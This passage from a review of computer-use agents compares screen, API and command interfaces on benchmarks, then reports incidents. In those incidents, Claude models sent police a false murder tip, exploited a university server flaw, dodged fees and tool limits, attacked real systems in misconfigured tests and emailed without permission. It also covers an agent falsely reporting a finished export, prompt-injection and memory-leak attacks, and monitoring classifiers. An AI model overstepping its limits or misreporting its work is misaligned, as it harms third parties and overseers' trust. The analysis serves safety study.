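| Map | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Several sites | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

On the two sites with good APIs, the API agent scored more than twice as high as the browsing agent, and adding the browser barely raised its score. On the shop's administration site and the forum, the agent that used both did far better than either of the others.

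The combined agent scored 51.9% on the forum, more than the other two agents' scores added together, so it must have completed some tasks that neither of them did. A task on the administration site shows how this can happen. The task was to delete all the negative reviews of one product, but the API had no function for reviews, and finding the product by clicking took too many steps. The combined agent got the product's address from the API, opened that page in the browser and deleted the reviews there.

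The API agent's score on the forum about doubled, from 9.4% to 18.9%, when Song and colleagues added 13 functions to the forum's API. The API originally had only 18 functions and none for voting on posts. They modelled the new functions on the real Reddit, without looking at the WebArena tasks. They also examined 100 of this agent's tasks across all the sites and found that 50 were impossible with the API alone. The agent completed 33 of the other 50.

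An API agent also needs documentation for every site, which somebody has to find or write, while a browsing agent can start on a new site straight away. GitLab's API has 988 functions, too many to describe in full in a prompt, so the agent received a list with a short description of each and looked up the details it needed. The tasks that the API could handle took an average of 2.1 API calls. But the agent averaged 7.8 steps per task, because it also used steps to read documentation, fix errors and check results. Some sites have no suitable API, and Song and colleagues give shopping on Amazon as an example.

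The API agent's 14-point lead over the standard browsing agent is partly due to how poorly the browsing agent used its browser. AgentOccam, which appeared in the same month, reached 43.1% on WebArena by clicking and typing alone, although with a different model.

### Writing software through the screen

In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) tested agents in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. They ran 20 tasks from each of 15 groups, which include repairing bugs, reproducing a web page from a picture and proving theorems.

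The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 10.2% using only a keyboard and mouse, and 46.8% when it could also edit files and run terminal commands directly. The other four models also improved. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

The screen agents had major problems editing text. They put code in the wrong place, indented it incorrectly or typed it into a search bar because they hadn't detected which part of the window was active. They often failed to recover from these errors. A command that replaces one piece of text in a file avoids all of them.

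The test also suited commands in other ways. Each run ended after 20 steps, and one command can replace many clicks. Most tasks produce code, which is easy to write directly to a file. On the more general tasks, such as changing the editor's settings, Claude scored 20.0% with or without the commands.

Aggarwal and Welleck then wrote extra commands for four groups of tasks. One command showed a live preview of a web page, and another listed the structure of a code repository. Each command ran a fixed sequence of ordinary clicks and key presses, so an agent could in principle have done the same things with the mouse and keyboard.

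| Task | Screen only | With file and terminal commands | With the extra commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 0% | 15% | 19% |
| Reproducing a web page | 23.5% | 48.1% | 79.5% |
| Reproducing a chart | 2.7% | 25.3% | 61.6% |
| Writing database queries | 0% | 7% | 17% |

The extra commands saved the agent from carrying out each sequence, but they also showed it which functions were worth using. That information alone can matter a great deal. In one group of tasks that required renaming something throughout a program, Claude failed every time until the researchers told it to use the editor's renaming tool, and then it succeeded half the time.

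The gap between the interfaces narrowed over time. In a revised version of *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), the scores were 22.9% with the screen alone and 50.7% with file and terminal commands. The gap had fallen from 36.6 to 27.8 points, although the set of tasks had also changed. In later work, Aggarwal and Welleck say the gap has been narrowing with each generation of Claude.

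### 440 tasks with identical goals and checks

The agents in these two experiments could write their own code, so an agent that programmed well could work around a missing command. Zhou and colleagues removed this possibility in *GUI vs. CLI* (June 2026). They compared mouse and keyboard control with a set of prepared commands on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including the sound editor Audacity, the diagram editor draw.io and LibreOffice.

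Both kinds of agent received the same instruction, started from the same state and faced the same automatic checks. Many original instructions specified which menus to use, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the result. They also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface and added others to balance the set.

The screen agents worked from screenshots and could not run code. They weren't allowed to open a terminal even by clicking on it, a shortcut that Epoch AI had found in many OSWorld tasks. The command agents could inspect files, but they had to make every change through CLI-Anything, a collection of command sets for desktop programs, rather than by editing files directly or writing scripts. These rules were in the prompts, so the comparison depended on the models following them.

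| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The best screen agent beat the best command agent by 11 points, even though it used the older GPT-5.4. Three models attempted the tasks both ways, and each scored about twice as high or more through the screen. The harnesses differed, since the command agents ran inside the companies' own coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps in the same direction for all three models.

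Commands were faster. GPT-5.5 took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 seconds for GPT-5.4 using the screen.

Although the commands limited what an agent could do, GPT-5.5 did twice as well with them as GPT-5.4. The gap was wider on LibreOffice text documents, where GPT-5.5 succeeded 64.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 succeeded 5.1%.

### Which tasks suited each interface

The command agent did better with computer-aided design, text documents, visual design and a game-making program, but much worse with sound editing, presentations and web browsing. The last column below gives its scores after the researchers added missing commands.

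| Type of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Added commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Computer-aided design | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Text documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
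| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Video calls | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game making | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Agents that use commands are strong at visual design tasks. Many of these tasks involve diagrams, and a diagram file is mainly a list of labelled shapes and the connections between them. One task asks for a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, labelled boxes and two connecting arrows. Every command agent completed it by adding the items one at a time. The screen agents all failed, and the recorded runs ended at the step limit with most of the diagram still missing.

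The opposite happened when the task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. The screen agents created a label track from the menu, typed the titles and saved the project. The command agents all failed because their commands couldn't reliably add labels to an Audacity project. The outcome depended on what the command set included, which a user would have trouble predicting from the task.

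### Adding the missing commands

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs of the best command agent and attributed 75 of them mainly to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one of those runs, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD design. It found the FreeCAD commands, but they could open only their own file format and crashed on a normal FreeCAD file.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.5 repair the commands. It went through the following steps for each program:

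1. Read the code of the automatic checks and of the existing commands.
2. Decide, for each check, whether the commands could reliably produce the result that the check looks for.
3. Write or repair commands wherever they could not.
4. Test the new commands with the real checks, then update the documentation.

The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. After the repairs, they could satisfy all of them, and GPT-5.5 completed 305 tasks (69.3%), up from 212. Its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds.

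The 69.3% doesn't show that commands are better than the screen, because the repairs used the tests' own checks, and GPT-5.5 could see exactly which settings and files would be checked. A developer who writes commands for other people has to guess what they will need. The repaired commands might therefore do much worse on new tasks, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They treat the result as a diagnosis and say it should not count as a command agent's normal performance.

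The experiment shows that many of the command agent's failures came from its commands rather than the model, since the same model completed 93 more tasks when it had better commands. It also shows that good coverage takes a lot of work, because even a large ready-made collection of commands fell far short of what these ordinary tasks needed.

Missing commands were the main cause of 94% of the 228 failures, but adding them brought a net gain of only 93 tasks, about 41% of those failures, so other problems also contributed. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent still has to pick the right commands and combine them properly. They also gave each failed run only one main cause, and some runs may have had a second problem that appeared once the first was gone.

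After the repairs, scores fell by only three tasks on text documents and two on spreadsheets, which could be chance. But the drops mean that 69.3% isn't a strict ceiling, although the paper calls it an "upper bound".

### Where the screen agents failed

In 49 of 80 failed screen runs, the agent made a mistake in carrying out the steps, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon. In the other 31, it couldn't find the right menu or setting. Some agents also failed to check their work. In one run, GPT-5.4 added three labels to a podcast at the correct times and went through a dialog to export them as a text file. It then reported that it was done, but the file didn't exist.

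The researchers also added step-by-step directions to the screen agent's instructions for 176 tasks, such as which menu to open and how to rename a track. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. GPT-5.4 could evidently already recall the procedures or work them out, and most of its failures came from errors in carrying them out.

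The screen agent received less help than the command agent, which gained abilities it had lacked. A screen agent can already reach every function that the program shows on screen, so it could not be helped in the same way.

Even identical checks can favour one interface. In one task, the agent had to add a sphere to a FreeCAD design and label it "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object a hidden internal name as well as a label, and a sphere added from the menu automatically gets the internal name "Sphere". The command agent made a sphere with the internal name "Planet" and failed because the check required the internal name "Sphere", which the instruction hadn't mentioned.

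### The same operations in both interfaces

Building the two interfaces together also makes the comparison fair. Aggarwal and Welleck did this in November 2026 with the programs they had written for four computer-vision competitions. They gave Gemini Flash models the same operations either as buttons and keyboard shortcuts on a screen or as text functions.

| Task | Text functions | Screen | Difference |
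|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Finding a destination by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Outlining moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

Each row uses a different measure of success, on a scale of 0 to 100. The agent scored slightly higher through the screen on two tasks and slightly lower on the other two. With the same model and the same available operations, working through a screen lowered this agent's accuracy little, if at all.

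The two interfaces probably look more alike on these tasks than they would in ordinary software. The hard part is recognising a room or choosing the right object, and the model has to do that however it sends its actions. The researchers expect capable agents to perform equally well with either interface in general, but accept that one may be more efficient.

Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 test by NeoCognition, which develops agents meant to become specialists in a particular workplace, according to AI Engineer's *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*. They say the strongest agents in this test did at least as well through the screen as through APIs, but they give no figures, so the result adds only limited support to their own.

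These results don't contradict the large advantage for commands in *Programming with Pixels*. Its screen agents were much worse at using a mouse, and the commands let them edit text directly instead of through a crowded window.

### Choosing between a click and a command

An agent with both interfaces could use whichever suits the task. The scores from *GUI vs. CLI* allow a rough estimate of the benefit. An agent that used the original commands for the four types of work where they did better, and the screen for everything else, would complete 282 of the 440 tasks, or 64.1%, compared with 59.1% for the screen alone. This estimate relies on hindsight to pick the better interface and combines results from two different models. On the other hand, an agent that could choose for each task, or switch partway through, might do better.

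To compare these agents, researchers need checks that work whichever interface the agent uses. For *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose ten open-source programs, including Visual Studio Code and the 3D modelling program Blender, so that they could insert checking code that reports what each program is doing. For example, a task may require a program to pause at a certain line while the agent looks for a bug. A screenshot could miss the pause and no file may record it, but the inserted code reports it as soon as it happens.

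The agents in MCPWorld can use the screen, a set of functions, or both. The functions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for making programs' functions available to language models. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 75.12% of the 201 tasks. Many of the tasks are short, and 73 take a person no more than about five steps.

Having both interfaces doesn't help if the model chooses the wrong one. In *Beyond Browsing*, one task was to find the email address of the person who had made the most commits to a GitLab project. The API agent found it with a single call. The combined agent could have made the same call, but it went to the website, tried to count the commits page by page and ran out of steps.

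That agent used both interfaces in 77.7% of its tasks and succeeded in 42.0% of those. It used only the browser in 14.3%, with a success rate of 25.0%, and only the API in 8.0%, with a success rate of 40.0%. The low success rate for browsing alone may partly reflect bad choices like the one above. The agent may also have used only the browser when a task was hard or the API had nothing suitable.

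*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra commands can even make a model's results worse. It uses OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds more than 150 functions to the usual mouse and keyboard, such as one that changes a whole spreadsheet column. The table compares each model's results on the same tasks with and without these functions.

| Model | Success, screen only | Success with functions | Steps, screen only | Steps with functions |
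|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 28.2% | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 48.4% | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | 19.4 | 14.9 |

All five existing models did worse when they had more ways to act. The functions saved steps for three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its score still fell by 13.5 points.

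The models also differed widely in how often they used the functions. Hu and colleagues counted the calls in successful runs on tasks where functions should help. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.01 calls, while EvoCUA-32B averaged 6.23, the most of any model. EvoCUA-32B was also one of the two models whose success rate fell most. It was trained specifically to operate a screen and may have had little practice with functions, which would fit the pattern of models doing badly with action formats they haven't trained on.

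### Training a model to choose

Hu and colleagues trained ToolCUA, which starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, to choose between screen actions and function calls. Recordings of agents using a mouse and keyboard are plentiful, but recordings that mix clicks and function calls are rare. The researchers therefore had a language model invent functions that could replace parts of the existing recordings. For instance, a single function call could replace the series of clicks that opened Chrome's language settings.

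The invented functions didn't have to work, because the original recording already contained the screen that the clicks had led to, and the researchers could use that screen as the result of the call. They then turned some of the calls back into clicks and removed the corresponding functions from the list, so the model's examples included both using a function when one was available and clicking when it wasn't.

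After imitating these examples, ToolCUA practised choosing at the points where a run switched between clicks and functions. Finally, it attempted whole tasks in a working environment. The reward at this stage was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{success}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{tool}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The last two terms count only when the agent succeeds. The researchers had labelled each task by whether functions would help. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the agent used functions on a task where they help, or used none on a task where they don't, and 0 otherwise.

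$R_{\text{length}}$ depends on the number of steps $s$ compared with the average $\bar{s}$ for a group of attempts at the same task:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\bar{s}-s}{\bar{s}} & \text{if } s < \bar{s} \\[2ex] \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{s-\bar{s}}{30-\bar{s}}\right) & \text{if } s \ge \bar{s} \end{cases}$$

where 30 is the maximum number of steps in training. Suppose that functions help with a task and the average attempt takes 20 steps. A successful attempt that uses a function and takes 15 steps has a length term of 1.25, so it earns a bonus of $0.4 + 0.2 \times 1.25 = 0.65$. One that takes 25 steps and uses only the mouse and keyboard has a length term of about 0.61 and earns a bonus of 0.12. Both attempts completed the task, but training favours the first.

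The reward for using functions is crude, because an agent could earn it with one pointless call and then click through the rest of the task. The length term discourages this slightly, since the extra call adds a step.

The trained model was the only one in the table that did better with functions than without, by 3.9 points. It also needed about a quarter fewer steps and made an average of 2.11 calls, fewer than any of the models that used functions regularly. This suggests it had learned to call functions selectively.

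However, most of ToolCUA's improvement over its starting model was present even without functions during the test. Training raised its score with the screen alone from 29.0% to 42.9%. Even with functions, it scored far below the 61.9% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved with only a mouse and keyboard. So for these models, general skill with a computer mattered more than access to functions.

Some of the gain may also come from familiarity, because ToolCUA was trained on OSWorld-style tasks in single programs. It completed 23.9% of tasks that involve several programs, which the researchers kept out of training, and 33.8% of tasks in Windows programs, which it also hadn't been trained on.

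Code can take the place of prepared functions. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can write programs as well as use the screen, because clicking through long tasks is slow and unreliable. On OSWorld, it reports an average of 10.15 steps per task, compared with 15 for leading screen agents. Running a program may do much more in one step than a click does, so the saving in steps may be larger than the saving in time or money.

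### Tasks that need both

*RecreationWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, presents tasks that require both interfaces, whereas in most of these experiments an agent could in principle finish the job through either one. The agent receives a running program and has to write a working copy of it, usually without access to the original code. It has to operate the program to find out what it does and write code to produce the copy. It can then run the copy and compare the two on the screen.

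The benchmark has 250 of these tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Hidden tests check the copy's text, appearance and behaviour. For each task, the researchers first confirmed that the original program passes all the tests.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 58.1%, but it passed all the text and behaviour tests on only seven programs, or 2.8% of the tasks. The models were better at reproducing a program's appearance than how it responds to users or the results it calculates.

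*RecreationWorld* also measures how often an agent switches between using the screen and editing code. With Claude Opus 4.8, a typical run had 282.5 actions and about nine switches per 100 actions, or roughly 26 in all. On WeaveBench, which also involves both interfaces, a typical run had 178 actions and about three switches. An agent could do most of the work on WeaveBench in one interface before moving to the other, while copying a program requires it to switch repeatedly.

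GPT-6 Astra explored the original programs widely and relied heavily on the screen. The researchers caution that this approach may not have caused its high score, because the models differ in many other ways.

The skill seems to carry over to other work. The researchers collected 35,000 successful runs by Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model from the same company, and fine-tuned two other Qwen models on them. Both models improved on all five other benchmarks tested, including OSWorld 2.0, with gains of up to 17.9 points. Both also checked their results on the screen more often, a step GPT-5.4 had failed to take after exporting its podcast labels.

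## Unintended actions on real websites

The experiments so far mostly measured whether an agent finished its task. An agent on the live web can also do things that nobody asked for, and these can harm other people's websites. OpenAI's researchers considered this risk when they built WebGPT in 2021. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real sites. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

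### Why WebGPT's developers considered it safe

WebGPT had access to the live web during and after training. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behaviour if the model happened to try it and its answer scored well.

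The WebGPT paper rates the risk of unintended actions on real websites as very low, because the model could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. It accepts that a capable enough system might find a way around such limits, but considers WebGPT far too weak to do so. It argues that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with the model's capabilities, even during training.

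The WebGPT paper's argument that the model was safe depended on the model's weakness as well as its short list of commands. The models of 2026 are too capable for developers to rely on weakness.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's tip. Claude wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site had no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

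Anthropic had told Claude not to buy anything, open or log in to an account, enter personal data, or send anything destructive. The instructions didn't ban submitting forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but Claude would have had to recognise that itself. The instructions allowed anything they didn't ban, whereas WebGPT was limited to a list of commands.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So no detective spent time on the tip, but none of the precautions in Anthropic's test had stopped Claude from submitting it.

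Claude submitted the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police say they heard about it on October 7 (October 8, according to Anthropic's report). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. That's plausible given the task, but the tip could still have misled a detective.

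Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune specifies whether Claude worked from screenshots, clicked on page elements or sent the form some other way. Any of these methods could submit a form, so the incident isn't evidence against keyboard and mouse control in particular.

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting data that required an access token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

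Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it, so it exploited a flaw in the university's software and ran commands on the server. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. It also used access tokens from a local government's property map to send requests directly to the server behind the map. Fortune reported that a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

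The property-map requests went directly to a server, with no clicking on the map. The link-shortening case is closest to what the WebGPT team had warned about, because Claude got around the limits of a fetch tool, which is a narrow command for reading pages. A short list of commands is therefore weaker protection with a capable model than it was with WebGPT.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Reinforcement learning could encourage this. Suppose a training task is to get a figure from a database that charges a fee, and two of eight attempts get the figure by avoiding the fee while the other six stop. If the reward depends only on having the right figure, the calculation used for NorthCUA gives the two workarounds an advantage of +0.75 and the six attempts that stopped −0.25. Training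 would then make the workaround more likely. We can't tell from the incidents whether Claude learned its persistence this way.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It's harder to judge how often these unintended actions happen. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, the behaviour could occur once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

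Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began changing Claude's training. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every case in the report, though known cases are easier to block than new ones. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic acknowledged alignment training alone is not yet sufficient. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

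### Allowed actions and reachable systems

A developer can limit which actions a model may issue and, separately, what those actions can affect. CC-Net could click anywhere and press keys in a sandboxed browser, while WebGPT had only ten commands but used them on the live web.

| System | Actions | What the actions could reach |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop agents | Search and choose | A simulated shop |
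| CC-Net | Keyboard and mouse | Practice pages in a sandboxed browser |
| WebGPT | Ten text commands | The live web, for searching and reading |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in the July test | Included filling in and submitting forms | The live web |

If CC-Net had typed a false murder tip into one of its practice pages, the police would never have received it. The WebShop agents' purchases on the live Amazon site were also harmless because the researchers' code never passed them on.

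Limits on what a model's actions can reach work only if they are in place. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, Claude was told to attack supposedly simulated systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

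The models could already issue attack commands, so once the connection was open, little else prevented them from attacking real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. These incidents were more serious than the ones in the October report.

To test whether a model would stop once it realised that the systems were real, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In some of the original runs, the models did try to stop the task. But the result from the edited transcript suggests that a model's caution is a poor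 substitute for disconnecting the test from real systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that recent internal evaluations in the company's own sandbox tools found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach something outside. Models did take advantage of configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise any system outside the sandbox.

An agent in a sealed environment can't look up today's prices or book a real flight. For a test like the one with Haiku, developers could use saved copies of real sites, as World of Bits did in 2017. Forms submitted on a saved page don't reach the real site. However, a saved copy can't respond properly to an action that nobody recorded, so it is less realistic than the live site.

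### Prompt injection

In the October cases, as Anthropic describes them, nobody was trying to manipulate Claude. In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to manipulate an agent by putting instructions in text it will read, such as a web page, an email or a product review.

Text on a web page can cause unintended actions because the model chooses each action using both the user's instruction $i$ and the current observation $o_t$. Anyone who can write part of the page can write part of $o_t$. The model should follow only the instructions in $i$ and treat the page as information, but it receives both as input and has to distinguish them itself. Screenshots don't remove the problem, because a model that can read text on a screen can also read an attacker's instructions there.

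Suppose a review of a shirt on a shopping site contains instructions for any AI agent to open the customer's email and forward the latest messages. A WebShop agent has no command for opening an email, so the worst it could do is buy the wrong product. An agent that controls the keyboard and mouse on the customer's own computer might be able to follow those instructions.

An agent that can only search and read web pages can also be tricked into leaking personal information. In July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) described such an attack on Claude's everyday chat assistant. The assistant had a search tool and a page-fetching tool designed to be read-only. It could also use a summary of the user's past conversations and search the full history. During a conversation that looked innocent, it sent Paul's full name, employer and answers to security questions to a server standing in for the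 attacker's, without any sign to the user.

A read-only command can leak information because fetching a page sends a request, and whoever runs the site can see which page the agent requested. An attacker who influences that choice can learn something from it. The danger depends on what other information the agent has access to. WebGPT also sent queries and opened links, so its commands had a similar weakness in principle, but it had little to leak because its input contained a question and some web text, not a person's private history.

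Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters that look for them. Even a low success rate per attack can add up over many pages, though. If each attack succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attacks succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, an agent that meets 50 attacks has a 39% chance of falling for at least one. If safeguards reduced $q$ to 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. These rates are made up for illustration, and the formula assumes that the attacks are independent. A real attacker could keep changing the wording until they found an attack that succeeds much more often.

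### Asking a person before acting

A sensible precaution is to have the agent get a person's approval before it buys something, sends a message or submits a form. A person who read Claude's murder tip would probably have rejected it. Approval would also help against prompt injection when the attack ends in a visible action, such as an unexpected payment. It would be less useful against leaks through page requests, because an agent makes too many of them for a person to approve each one. A rule about forms and purchases would also not have covered the university server, where Claude submitted no form and bought nothing.

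Approvals also take time. If an agent submits 200 forms a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, a person spends 50 minutes a day checking them. If one form in a thousand is harmful, the person will see a bad one about every five working days, and may well have stopped reading closely by then, after approving hundreds of good ones. Nakano and colleagues raised a related concern that WebGPT's citations, by making its answers look authoritative, could contribute to "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. An agent's tidy summary of its next action could have the same effect.

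It makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and let the agent tick boxes and open menus by itself. But the agent can't always be trusted to decide when to ask. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, both while coding and while using a screen. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

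The harness can enforce the rule instead, but how easily depends on the interface. With a custom command such as "buy", the harness can pause for confirmation whenever the model uses that command. With an element click, it can usually read the button's label. A coordinate click gives it only a position such as (412, 88), so it needs another way to determine whether that is a "Submit" button or a blank part of the page. It could check the page's code, where there is any, or use a second model to check the screenshot, but the prompted critics that Lee, Khan and colleagues tested often failed to detect misplaced clicks.

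According to Anthropic, its tests now use a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. This takes far less human attention than approving every action, but nobody gets an alert about attempts the classifier misses.
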